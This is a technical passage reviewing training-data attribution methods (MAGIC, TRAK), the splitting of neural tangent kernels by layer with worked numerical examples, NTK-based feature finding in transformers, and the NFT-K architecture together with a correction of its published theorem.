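The highest scores since then have come from MAGIC, a method that does not use the kernel. *MAGIC* (2025) reports values near 1.0 when a random 1% of the training data is removed, in settings where competing methods often stay below 0.4. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains, MAGIC gives every training example a weight, initially 1, and differentiates the final output with respect to those weights through the entire training procedure. TRAK uses gradients from the end of training and assumes that the network is linear in its parameters around that point. MAGIC assumes only that the output is roughly linear in the example weights. This holds very well when few examples are removed, but the score declines when 20% of the data is removed. These scores are not directly comparable to TRAK's 0.355, which Park and colleagues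 measured by removing half of the data, but the comparison within *MAGIC* suggests that earlier methods scored lower largely because they did not account for training accurately.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that, for models with fewer parameters than training examples, replacing the network with its linear approximation causes errors as large as the influences being estimated. TRAK's shortcut for leaving out an example adds almost no error. TRAK's ranking of individual examples can therefore be quite wrong, but it can still tell examples that matter a lot from those that hardly matter, because its estimates stay large for important examples and much smaller for unrelated ones.

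Projection can close that gap. In a simulation with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues compared influences on a test point that was itself in the training set with influences on an unrelated one. They divided the 5% quantile of the first group by the 95% quantile of the second, so a ratio below 1 means the groups overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences, 1.42 with projection to 150 dimensions, 0.89 with 50 and 0.42 with 20. The ratio falls because the quantities $\phi_i^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i$, which govern how strongly each training example affects its own prediction, sum to the number of dimensions over the whole training set, so fewer dimensions leave less for each example. The projected kernels of Engel and colleagues use only inner products, with no inverse matrix, which may be why projection harmed them so little. The theory is only preliminary for networks with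 more parameters than training examples, which includes most deep networks.

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the test usually requires hundreds or even thousands of retrained models, too many for someone who just wants to tune an attribution method. The score also depends on the setup. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which used a small residual network on CIFAR-10, every method scored better when the pool of training examples under study was smaller. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes a related test that is closer to what a user might ask about a single decision. It measures how many of the top-ranked examples one must remove before the retrained network changes its prediction.

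Random variation between training runs also lowers the measured score. If this variation is as large as the real differences between subsets, even perfect attributions would reach an ordinary correlation of only about 0.71 with one training run per subset, and about 0.91 with five. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for this noise. Without them, a mediocre score may partly reflect too few training runs.

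The test's other limitation is that it adds up individual scores, which more retraining cannot fix. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which the output is 1 if the training set includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4, and is 0 otherwise. Groups 1 and 2 are interchangeable, as are 3 and 4. Removing any one group from the full set doesn't change the output, so each group looks unimportant on its own, but removing 1 and 2 together changes the output to 0. Individual scores cannot describe this, because their sums would have to be higher for $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$, which give 1, than for $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$, which give 0. Each of these two pairs of sets contains every group exactly once, so their total scores are equal whatever the individual scores are. Near-duplicates are common in real training data,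 and one score per example cannot fully describe their effect.

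## Dividing a decision among the layers

In the sum over training examples, each contribution $\alpha_i\Theta(x,x_i)$ is a weight times an inner product of two gradients. Both gradients have one entry per parameter, and every parameter belongs to a layer. Grouping the terms of the inner product by layer therefore splits each example's contribution into one part per layer.

Another approach uses the NTK of a separate, shorter network for each depth. The result is called the kernel of a layer in both approaches, but the two kernels measure different things and can give different rankings of a network's layers.

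### Splitting one network's kernel by its parameters

Let $\theta_\ell$ be the parameters of layer $\ell$, and count the output weights as a layer of their own, so that a network with $L$ hidden layers has $L+1$ groups of parameters. The layerwise kernel of layer $\ell$ is

$$G_\ell(x,x')=\nabla_{\theta_\ell}f(x)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_\ell}f(x')=\sum_{p\in\theta_\ell}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

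These kernels add up exactly to the NTK, and the proof takes one line. The NTK is a sum with one term per parameter, and every parameter is in exactly one group, so grouping the terms only changes the order of addition:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_p\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L+1}\;\sum_{p\in\theta_\ell}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L+1}G_\ell(x,x').$$

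This is exact at any width, before or after training. Each $G_\ell$ is an inner product of gradients, so it is also a kernel.

The groups can be finer or coarser than layers. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) separates the weights of each layer from its biases. Lyu (2026) uses two groups, hidden and output parameters, in *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs*, a study of networks trained to satisfy differential equations. Lyu notes that the smallest eigenvalue of the whole Gram matrix is at least the sum of the groups' smallest eigenvalues. So if one layer's Gram matrix is invertible, the whole matrix is too, and kernel regression works without a ridge.

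Some language models share parameters by using the same matrix to read words in and to score words at the output. The gradient for that matrix is a sum of two terms, one from each use, and multiplying two such gradients produces cross terms that belong to neither use alone. The proof still works if the shared matrix forms its own group, but its part of the kernel then doesn't correspond to a single place in the network.

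Substituting the split kernel into the kernel predictor gives

$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}A_{\ell i}(x),\qquad A_{\ell i}(x)=\alpha_i\,G_\ell(x,x_i).$$

The numbers $A_{\ell i}$ form a table with a row for each layer and a column for each training example. Each column adds up to the attribution of one training example, each row adds up to the contribution of one layer, and the whole table adds up to the output.

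The same table works for the surrogates of Engel and colleagues, with two adjustments. Their trace kernel divides by the lengths of the gradient vectors. The layers' parts still add up if they all use the same denominator, calculated from the gradients of all layers, but not if each layer uses its own. The surrogate's bias belongs to no layer, so it needs a separate row. With random projection, it makes sense to project each layer's gradients separately, because a single projection of the whole gradient mixes the layers.

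All rows of the table share the weights $\alpha_i$, because the weights come from the Gram matrix of the whole network. Changing the kernel of one layer therefore changes the weights, which changes the entries in all the other rows.

### What a layerwise kernel responds to

For a fully connected network without biases, the layerwise kernel has a simple form. The derivative of the output with respect to one weight in layer $\ell$ is the activation entering that weight, times the sensitivity of the output to the unit that the weight feeds. Write $\delta^{(\ell)}(x)$ for the list of these sensitivities, one for each unit in the layer, taken before the nonlinearity. Then

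$$G_\ell(x,x')=\bigl(h^{(\ell-1)}(x)\cdot h^{(\ell-1)}(x')\bigr)\,\bigl(\delta^{(\ell)}(x)\cdot\delta^{(\ell)}(x')\bigr).$$

In *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2021) call the two factors the forward and backward kernels. The forward kernel depends only on the layers before layer $\ell$, and the backward kernel depends mostly on layer $\ell$ and the layers after it. In a ten-layer network, the kernel of layer 7 is therefore large when the first six layers represent two inputs similarly and the output is sensitive to the same units of layer 7 for both. This kernel isolates the effect of changing layer 7's weights while the other weights stay fixed, but it still depends on the surrounding layers.

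Dandi and Jacot (2021) make the link to training explicit in *Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis*. If one freezes all other layers and trains only layer $\ell$, then $G_\ell$ replaces the NTK in the equation for how the outputs move. When all layers train together, the rate at which the loss falls also splits exactly. For squared loss, with $r$ for the list of errors on the training set and $H_\ell$ for the Gram matrix of $G_\ell$,

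$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|r\|^2=-\sum_\ell r^{\top}H_\ell\,r.$$

No term in this sum can be negative, so at each moment every layer's update either helps reduce the training loss or leaves it unchanged. A layer's contribution to a single decision, however, can be negative even if the layer helped reduce the loss throughout training.

The last-layer kernel uses only the output weights, which takes little compute but can distort the result. In uncertainty estimation, the common shortcut of treating only the output weights as uncertain makes networks overconfident because it ignores uncertainty in the earlier weights. In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) correct for this by approximating the gradients of all the earlier layers with a linear function of the last hidden layer's activations. They prove that this correction never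 lowers the estimated uncertainty.

Where the approximation is accurate, the earlier layers' kernel uses the same features as the last layer's kernel and only weights them differently. The rows of the table are therefore based on the same features and shouldn't be read as independent reasons for the decision.

### Kernels of truncated networks

Alemohammad and colleagues use a different construction in NFT-K. They attach separate output weights to each hidden layer, so that hidden layer $\ell$ has its own output

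$$f^{(\ell)}(x)=V^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell)}(x).$$

This is the output of a complete network that stops after $\ell$ hidden layers. Its infinite-width NTK is the depth-$\ell$ kernel, $\Theta_\ell$. NFT-K uses one such kernel for each hidden layer and multiplies it by a learned layer weight.

The recursion from the first section, which also appears in *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks* (2021), relates the two constructions for a bias-free ReLU network. It multiplies the depth-$(\ell-1)$ kernel by a factor that accounts for the extra layer and adds a term for the new output weights, so the depth-$\ell$ kernel contains the one before it. Applying the recursion repeatedly shows that the depth-7 kernel is the sum of eight layerwise kernels, one for each of the seven hidden layers and one for the output weights attached to layer 7. When an input is compared with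 itself, each of the eight equals 1, so the weights of layer 7 supply only an eighth of the depth-7 kernel's value.

The depth-7 kernel also excludes everything after layer 7 in the full network, whereas the layerwise kernel of layer 7 includes those later layers through the backward factor. A large contribution from the depth-7 kernel would mean that a network of that depth provides useful similarities for the task, but not that the seventh layer's weights are responsible for the decision.

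One can still build a table of attributions if the kernel predictor uses the sum $\sum_\ell c_\ell\Theta_\ell$ with fixed positive numbers $c_\ell$. The entry for depth $\ell$ and training example $i$ is then $\alpha_i\,c_\ell\,\Theta_\ell(x,x_i)$, and the entries add up to the output as before. However, the rows now correspond to whole networks that overlap, and the first layer's weights contribute to every row.

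### A worked example

This example uses the author's own calculations, not published results. The three inputs are unit vectors in a plane. One training input lies at 0 degrees with the label $+1$, the other lies at 90 degrees with the label $-1$, and the test input lies at 30 degrees. The network is an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. The kernel predictor uses no ridge regularization and omits the network's random initial output.

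*First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) gives the NTK of this network as $\kappa_1(u)+u\,\kappa_0(u)$, where $u$ is the cosine of the angle between two inputs. The output weights contribute $\kappa_1(u)$, and the first layer's weights contribute $u\,\kappa_0(u)$.

| Angle | First-layer weights | Output weights | Whole NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 30° | 0.722 | 0.881 | 1.603 |
| 60° | 0.333 | 0.609 | 0.942 |
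| 90° | 0 | 0.318 | 0.318 |

The two training inputs are 90 degrees apart, so the Gram matrix has 2 on its diagonal and 0.318 elsewhere. Solving for the weights gives $\alpha=\pm1/(2-0.318)=\pm0.595$. The test input is 30 degrees from the first training input and 60 degrees from the second, which leads to this table of attributions:

| | Input at 0° (+1) | Input at 90° (−1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
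| First-layer weights | 0.429 | −0.198 | 0.231 |
| Output weights | 0.524 | −0.362 | 0.162 |
| Sum | 0.953 | −0.560 | 0.393 |

The output is 0.393, and the first layer's weights contribute 59% of it. The output weights have larger individual entries, but these largely cancel because the test input is fairly similar to both training inputs under the output weights' kernel. The first layer's kernel falls off faster as the angle between inputs grows, so it separates the two training inputs better. Ranking the layers by the size of their individual entries would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by their sums.

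Dandi and Jacot show that this difference between early and late layers is systematic. They expand both kernels in powers of $u$, where higher powers correspond to functions that vary more rapidly from one input to the next. The first layer's kernel gives more weight to the higher powers than the output weights' kernel does. Dandi and Jacot state that the first layer's coefficient of $u^k$ is $k^2$ times the output weights' coefficient. For the ReLU formulas here, the factor is only $k$, because $\kappa_0$ is the derivative of $\kappa_1$. For $u^2$, the coefficients are $1/\pi$ and $1/(2\pi)$. Both factors grow with $k$, so the effect has the same direction. They also measured the effect in finite ReLU networks with four layers, on synthetic data and on images of handwritten digits.

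The 59% is a share of a sum, not how much the output would fall if the first layer had not been trained. Training only the first layer gives an output of 0.388, and training only the output weights gives 0.399, slightly more than the full network. Either layer can therefore produce nearly the same answer without the other. Finding out what happens when a layer changes requires a separate test that intervenes on the layer.

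### Layer shares depend on scale

Now let the kernel be the equally weighted sum of the depth-1 and depth-2 kernels. The depth-2 kernel is 2.244 at 30 degrees, 1.351 at 60 degrees and 0.686 at 90 degrees. The predictor's weights become $\pm0.250$. The depth-1 kernel contributes 0.165 to the output and the depth-2 kernel 0.223, so the deeper network appears to matter more.

But the depth-2 kernel is larger, with 3 on its diagonal against 2 for the depth-1 kernel. A common remedy is to divide each kernel by its network's number of weight layers, so that every input has similarity 1 to itself. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) does this for networks without biases. After the division, the depth-1 kernel contributes 0.205 and the depth-2 kernel 0.185. This reverses their order, although the output is 0.389 with or without the division.

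Layerwise kernels have a similar problem. Multiplying the first layer's weights by $\sqrt2$ and dividing the output weights by $\sqrt2$ doesn't change the function a ReLU network computes, because the two changes cancel. But the gradients for the first layer's weights shrink by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and those for the output weights grow by $\sqrt2$, so the first layer's kernel halves and the output weights' kernel doubles. In the same example, the first layer now gets 0.104 and the output weights get 0.292.

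| Kernel | First part | Second part | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layerwise (first layer, output weights) | 0.231 | 0.162 | 0.393 |
| Layerwise, after rescaling the weights | 0.104 | 0.292 | 0.396 |
| Depth 1 plus depth 2 | 0.165 | 0.223 | 0.389 |
| Depth 1 plus depth 2, each scaled to 1 on the diagonal | 0.205 | 0.185 | 0.389 |

(The entries are rounded separately, so some rows are off by 0.001.)

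A statement such as "layer 2 supplies 57% of this decision" therefore means little without the construction and scale used to calculate the percentage. All four versions give an output between 0.389 and 0.396, so comparing their predictions barely helps in choosing among them. Infinite-width theory sets the scale by convention, through the variance of the starting weights. In a trained network, the sizes of the weights and the layer shares also depend on the starting values, the optimizer and any penalty on large weights.

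Even with the scale settled, the depth-1 and depth-2 shares differ from the contributions of each layer's weights. In the version without scaling, splitting the two kernels into their layerwise parts and regrouping those parts by layer attributes 0.190 of the output to the first hidden layer's weights, 0.078 to the second hidden layer's weights, and 0.120 to the two sets of output weights. Taking the depth-2 kernel's share of 0.223 as the second hidden layer's contribution would therefore overstate it almost threefold.

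Some studies avoid the problem of scale by comparing only the pattern of a kernel. Lou and colleagues measured how well each layerwise Gram matrix aligns with a matrix that records which training examples share a label. Their score divides out the size of both matrices and lies between 0 and 1. In ten-layer fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the alignment rose most in certain middle layers and was generally lowest in the first and last layers. But a kernel with a perfect pattern can still contribute very little to the output if it is small. Measuring how far a layer's first updates move the outputs towards the labels requires the version of the score that keeps the size, and that version depends on scale.

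### Finding features in the layers of a transformer

Layerwise kernels can also be used to find where in a network a particular feature appears, a more modest goal than dividing up a decision. Lin (2025) tried this in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, using kernels computed from trained networks. An earlier post, *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, covered only toy models, with transformers, the type of network behind current language models, as the proposed next step. The 2026 revision of the paper includes transformers.

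The method uses the eigenvectors of a layer's Gram matrix. For a dataset of $N$ inputs, each eigenvector has $N$ entries, one per input. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the patterns across the dataset that the layer's kernel responds to most strongly. If the entries of one of these eigenvectors are high for sentences about to continue with a noun and low for all others, it is a candidate for a feature that detects nouns.

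Lin first used a task with a known answer. A one-layer transformer learned to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 29, so that $20+15$ gives 6. Researchers had already worked out how such networks do this. The networks convert $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines at a few frequencies, combine these into sines and cosines of $a+b$, and use the results to pick the right answer. Lin's network used two frequencies, so each family of features has four members, a sine and a cosine at each frequency.

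The eigenvalues of the layers' kernels differed by orders of magnitude, so the NTK of the whole network mostly reflected the part with the largest eigenvalues. Lin attributes the differences in scale to the absence of layer normalization, a step that rescales the activations inside most transformers. To keep that one part from dominating the analysis, Lin analyzed each layer's kernel separately. The differences then don't interfere with finding features, but anyone dividing an output among these layers would still have to account for them.

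To measure alignment, Lin normalized the leading eigenvectors and a family of features, then added up the squared inner products between them. A score of 4 would mean that the eigenvectors span the whole family.

| Parameters | Eigenvectors | Features of $a$ and $b$ | Features of $a+b$ | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (values and output) | top 5 | 3.86 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Feedforward input | top 5 | 3.89 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
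| Feedforward output | top 5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Feedforward output | next 4 | 0.02 | 3.94 | 0.14 |
| Final output matrix | top 5 | 0.02 | 3.97 | 0.14 |
| Final output matrix | next 4 | 3.92 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The order of the layers fits the known method. The separate features of $a$ and $b$ are strongest in the attention and feedforward input weights, and the features of $a + b$ are strongest in the final output matrix.

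This was one of the cleanest runs. Lin repeated the analysis with four other random starts, and the 24 main scores ranged from 38% to 98% of their maximum, with 22 above half. Three of these four networks had not fully learned the task, and the one with the lowest test accuracy, 67%, had no score above 70%.

High alignment also does not prove that a layer learned the feature. In a simpler network for the same task, with one hidden layer, the leading eigenvectors aligned with the features of $a$ and $b$ even before training. Lin traces this to the first layer's kernel, which contains the factor $x\cdot x'$. The data encode the two numbers so that this factor is zero unless two inputs have the same $a$ or the same $b$, and that structure alone is enough to produce the waves.

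For any one class, the kernel of the final output matrix is the last-layer kernel without normalization. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to find the main directions of variation, would therefore find the same eigenvectors in the last layer's activations if it didn't subtract their mean. Gradients can add information in earlier layers, where the kernel also depends on how the rest of the network uses the activations.

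### Finding grammar in a language model

Lin then moved to Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model with 18 layers. Writing out the gradients for this model is impractical. Lin estimates that they would take up 40,000 gigabytes even for 1,000 inputs, 100 classes and 100 million parameters.

The Lanczos method gets around this because it needs only the product of the Gram matrix with a vector, never the matrix itself. Let $J$ be the table of gradients, with a row for each combination of input and output and a column for each parameter, so that $K=JJ^{\top}$. For any vector $v$, one can then compute

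$$Kv=J\,(J^{\top}v)$$

in two steps. The first computes the gradient of a weighted sum of the network's outputs, with the entries of $v$ as weights. This gives a direction in the space of parameters. The second computes how fast each output changes when the parameters move in that direction. Standard software does both without storing $J$, and it can work through the dataset in small batches.

The Lanczos method starts with a vector and multiplies it by $K$ repeatedly, each time removing the overlap with the vectors it already has. It then approximates the leading eigenvectors of $K$ by solving a small eigenvalue problem within the space these vectors span. Lin used $2k$ multiplications to find $k$ eigenvectors, so finding 25 for each layer took 50 multiplications.

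Another difficulty is that the model has 262,144 logits, one for each vocabulary entry. But they are all linear functions of the same 640 activations at the end of the network, so Lin computed gradients of those activations and corrected for the matrix that turns them into logits. This gives the same leading eigenvectors with far less computation.

The dataset was 1,024 passages from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, each passage 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). A language tool labeled the next word for eight parts of speech and six other grammatical properties, such as plural or past tense. For each property, Lin used half of the passages to pick the best eigenvector from any layer, then tested it on the other half. The score was the probability that a random passage with the property ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing would score 0.5.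 Lin compared the eigenvectors with PCA on each layer's activations, using the same number of directions per layer.

The kernel's eigenvectors scored higher than PCA on 13 of the 14 properties. For nouns, the kernel scored 0.994 and PCA 0.964, and for plurals, 0.799 and 0.718. The exception was the third person, where PCA scored 0.859 and the kernel 0.841. On three other random samples of passages, the kernel scored higher in 36 of 41 comparisons. The advantage is fairly consistent but often small. PCA is also a modest baseline, although Lin argues that the dataset was probably too small to train a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for finding features in language models.

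The layer that contained the best eigenvector was less consistent. For nouns it was layer 15 in the main sample and layers 16, 16 and 12 in the others. For verbs it was layers 15, 12, 16 and 14 across the four samples. The best eigenvectors in the four samples all came from layers 11 to 17, so the method identifies the later part of the network but not a specific layer. Lin computed kernels only for the output matrix of each layer's feedforward part, so the search did not cover attention.

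None of these experiments divides a single decision among the layers. An eigenvector describes a pattern across a whole dataset, and computing it requires neither training labels nor the weights $\alpha_i$ of a kernel predictor. It can show that the gradients of layer 15 distinguish nouns from other words, but not how much layer 15 contributed when the model chose "kitchen" in a particular sentence. Lin also calls the results correlational, because no experiment changed a feature to see whether the model's behavior changed.

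## Training a network with a separate kernel for each layer

The layerwise kernels in the previous section describe an already trained network. In a paper at ICASSP 2022, a signal-processing conference, Alemohammad and colleagues changed the network so that every hidden layer feeds directly into the logits and a learned number controls how much each layer counts for each class. They called the design NFT-K, for non-fungible tangent kernels, because the layers it selects cannot be exchanged for the ones it drops.

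### An output for every hidden layer

As the previous section explained, each hidden layer $\ell$ in NFT-K has its own output $f^{(\ell)}(x)$. The output weights that produce it are the layer's head. Each logit is a weighted sum of the heads' outputs:

$$f_c(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\omega_{\ell c}\,f^{(\ell)}_c(x).$$

Here $\omega_{\ell c}$ is the layer weight of layer $\ell$ for class $c$. A ten-layer network that classifies the ten digits has 100 layer weights. Suppose the only nonzero layer weights for the digit 4 are 0.5 for layer 1 and 0.3 for layer 7. If the heads of these layers score an image 2 and −1 for that digit, the digit's logit is $0.5\cdot2-0.3\cdot1=0.7$.

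The extra heads add few parameters. A head for ten classes has 2,560 weights, about 4% of the 65,792 weights and biases between two hidden layers of 256 units.

The same group at Rice University also developed a finer-grained design. In *NeuroView*, Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2021) connected every unit of an image network to one wide linear classifier, which has one weight for each unit and class. A sigmoid function first squeezes each unit's output into the range from 0 to 1. A convolutional unit produces a map of these values, so the network keeps only their maximum or mean. NFT-K leaves far fewer numbers to read, but its layer weights are harder to compare because it splits every connection into a head weight and a layer weight, and nothing confines a head's output to a fixed range.

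### Training the network and the layer weights in turn

Let $\Omega$ stand for all the layer weights and $\theta$ for all the other parameters, heads included. NFT-K's training problem is

$$\min_{\Omega\ge0}\;\min_{\theta}\;\Bigl(L(\theta,\Omega)+\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2\Bigr),$$

where $L$ is the mean squared error and $\theta_0$ holds the starting values. Alemohammad and colleagues solve it by alternating minimization. They first hold the layer weights fixed and run gradient descent on $\theta$ until it converges. Then they hold $\theta$ fixed and update the layer weights:

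$$\omega_{\ell c}\leftarrow\max\Bigl(0,\;\omega_{\ell c}-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\omega_{\ell c}}\Bigr).$$

Taking the maximum with zero projects the layer weights back onto the allowed range. For example, a layer weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 1 and a step size of 0.05 would land at −0.03, so it becomes 0. (The constraint in their text is strictly positive, but their results contain many exact zeros, so in practice they must have allowed zero.)

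Their experiments follow this scheme only loosely. For digits, they used one optimizer for $\theta$ and another for $\Omega$. For movie reviews, they used a single optimizer for all the parameters, which suggests that the layer weights and the rest of the network were updated together. They also used ordinary weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero rather than towards their starting values. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Regularization Matters* that the usual NTK analysis does not work with that penalty. The difference is mostly formal here because the penalty was tiny. With the digit network's settings, it would shrink a weight by only about half a percent over a hundred passes through the training data.

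### Deriving the combined kernel

For fixed layer weights, NFT-K is a network like any other, and one can work out its NTK directly. Each logit is a weighted sum of head outputs, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients. Multiplying two such gradients gives

$$\nabla_\theta f_c(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_c(x')=\sum_{\ell}\omega_{\ell c}^2\,\nabla_\theta f^{(\ell)}_c(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f^{(\ell)}_c(x')\;+\;\sum_{\ell\ne m}\omega_{\ell c}\,\omega_{mc}\,\nabla_\theta f^{(\ell)}_c(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f^{(m)}_c(x').$$

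The products in the first sum are NTKs of complete networks that stop at layer $\ell$, and at infinite width they become the depth-$\ell$ kernels $\Theta_\ell$. The second sum contains the cross terms, which pair the head of one layer with the head of another.

The heads' own weights add nothing to the cross terms, because changing the head of layer 3 has no effect on the output of the head of layer 7. The hidden weights are a different matter, since the weights of layers 1 to 3 affect both heads. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) writes gradients in a form that helps here, as output weights times a table of derivatives. Let $n$ be the width and $v_\ell$ the output weights of head $\ell$ for class $c$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, with the head's output divided by $\sqrt n$ as in the first section. Let $J_\ell(x)$ hold the derivatives of the activations $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ with respect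 to the hidden weights and biases. The gradient with respect to these parameters is $J_\ell(x)^{\top}v_\ell/\sqrt n$, and the cross term becomes

$$\frac1n\,v_\ell^{\top}M\,v_m=\frac1n\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\,v_{\ell i}\,v_{mj},\qquad M=J_\ell(x)\,J_m(x')^{\top}.$$

The two heads start from independent draws with mean zero, and $M$ doesn't depend on either head because the hidden layers don't use them. The sum therefore averages to zero. The typical size of the whole expression is $\sqrt{\sum_{ij}M_{ij}^2}\,/\,n$. In a wide random network, the entries of $M$ are at most of order 1 on the diagonal and of order $1/\sqrt n$ elsewhere, so the sum of their squares is at most of order $n$. The cross term is then at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ and vanishes as the width grows.

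The terms with $\ell=m$ do not cancel because they contain the squares $v_{\ell i}^2$, which are never negative. At width 256, $1/\sqrt n$ is about 6%, a rough estimate of the size of the cross terms in the digit networks that Alemohammad and colleagues trained.

The terms that connect different classes disappear for the same reason. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) shows by induction over the layers that the infinite-width NTK between two different outputs of a network is zero, because their output weights are independent. Each class therefore has a kernel of its own,

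$$K_c(x,x')=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\omega_{\ell c}^2\,\Theta_\ell(x,x'),$$

and the regression runs separately for each class.

Alemohammad and colleagues rely on *Tensor Programs II* for this step instead of writing it out. That paper requires the output weights to be independent draws with mean zero and to appear nowhere else in the network, and NFT-K's heads meet this condition. But the proof covers only the kernel at initialization, and the theorem about NFT-K also requires the kernel to stay constant during training. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) deals with training for general architectures. It explains that constancy during training needs a separate argument because, after the first training step, the weights in the backward pass can no longer be treated as independent of those in the forward pass.

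### Correcting the printed theorem

The October 2021 preprint of NFT-K gives the output of the trained network as

$$f(x)=K(x,X)\,\bigl(K(X,X)+\lambda I\bigr)\,Y,\qquad K=\sum_\ell\omega_\ell\,\Theta_\ell.$$

The formula appears to contain two errors.

The formula lacks the inverse used in kernel ridge regression. In the earlier example with one 4 and one 9, the correct formula gave an output of 1 without a ridge and 0.5 with a ridge of 0.2. Without the inverse, the outputs would be 0.04 and 0.08, so a larger ridge would strengthen the prediction instead of weakening it. The omission is almost certainly a slip, because Alemohammad and colleagues describe the result in words as kernel ridge regression. Restoring the inverse does not change their argument.

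The other error is that the layer weights enter the formula linearly, while the derivation above gives their squares. The squares are correct for the two-parameter network from the first section, whose gradients at the inputs 1 and 2 were $(3,2)$ and $(6,4)$ and whose NTK was 26. Multiplying the network's output by 0.5 halves both gradients, so the NTK becomes $1.5\cdot3+1\cdot2=6.5$, a quarter of its old value, whereas the linear formula would give 13.

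Squaring changes how a layer's weight determines its share of the combined kernel. If two layers have weights of 0.8 and 0.4 and kernels of equal size, the linear formula gives them 67% and 33% of the combined kernel, while the squared formula gives them 80% and 20%. Squaring preserves the order of the weights and keeps zeros at zero. It also leaves the range of possible kernels unchanged, because every nonnegative number is the square of some layer weight. The printed statement would be correct if the network multiplied each head by $\sqrt{\omega_{\ell c}}$.

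Squaring the layer weights also removes the need to constrain them to be nonnegative. A negative linear weight could stop the combined kernel from being positive semidefinite, but the sign of a squared weight makes no difference at infinite width, because a head with a negative layer weight is as good as its mirror image with a positive one.

Hu, Li and Yu (2019) proved in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* that gradient descent with the distance penalty leads to the ridge formula if the learning rate is small enough, as outlined in the first section. They sum the squared errors over the training set, while NFT-K averages them, which makes the penalty relatively stronger. The ridge for NFT-K should therefore be $\lambda$ times the number of training examples. To make the output start at exactly zero without changing the NTK, Hu and colleagues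 suggest training two copies of the network that start with identical parameters and using the difference between their outputs, divided by $\sqrt2$. Alemohammad and colleagues don't mention such a step, and without it the random initial outputs of all the heads remain in the prediction.

### The link to multiple kernel learning

Multiple kernel learning combines several candidate kernels with nonnegative weights and learns these weights along with the predictor. In NFT-K, the candidates are the depth-1 to depth-$L$ kernels, and the weight of each is $\mu_\ell=\omega_\ell^2$ (for one class at a time). With fixed weights, the best predictor is kernel ridge regression, so alternately training the network and the layer weights amounts to multiple kernel learning at infinite width.

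The connection also exposes a gap in NFT-K's training problem. Suppose that every head starts with an output of zero, and sum the squared errors over the training set. The lowest value that the error plus the penalty can reach for given weights is then

$$E(\mu)=\lambda\,y^{\top}(K_\mu+\lambda I)^{-1}y,\qquad K_\mu=\sum_\ell\mu_\ell K_\ell,$$

where $K_\ell$ is the Gram matrix of the depth-$\ell$ kernel. Writing $\alpha=(K_\mu+\lambda I)^{-1}y$ as before, its derivative is

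$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial\mu_\ell}=-\lambda\,\alpha^{\top}K_\ell\,\alpha\;\le\;0.$$

Raising a layer's weight can therefore never make the training objective worse. A larger kernel lets the network fit the targets while moving its parameters less, and the penalty depends only on that movement. Multiple kernel learning normally limits the total weight, for example by requiring the weights to add up to 1. Increasing one weight then eventually requires reducing another, and the weights of the least useful kernels can fall to zero. NFT-K has no such limit, so under the theorem's assumptions it would keep increasing every positive layer weight and would never drop a layer. A weight that started at zero would stay there, because the derivative with respect to $\omega_\ell$ is the derivative above multiplied by $2\omega_\ell$.

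In their experiments, however, Alemohammad and colleagues found that about half of the layer weights were zero. The infinite-width theory doesn't account for these zeros, so they must come from something specific to the finite networks, such as the random starting values.

### Accuracy on digits and movie reviews

The digit experiments used MNIST and networks with 256 units per hidden layer. The review experiments used the Large Movie Review dataset, where the task is to classify reviews as positive or negative, and networks with 128 units per layer. Alemohammad and colleagues represented each review as 768 numbers by combining the word embeddings of the smallest GPT-2 language model over the whole review and adjusting for the review's length.

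| Task | Hidden layers | Ordinary network | NFT-K | Number of layer weights | Share at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 96.89% | 97.25% | 100 | 53.0% |
| Digits | 20 | 97.22% | 95.23% | 200 | 45.5% |
| Reviews | 5 | 86.73% | 86.4% | 10 | 50% |
| Reviews | 10 | 86.31% | 86.7% | 20 | 45% |

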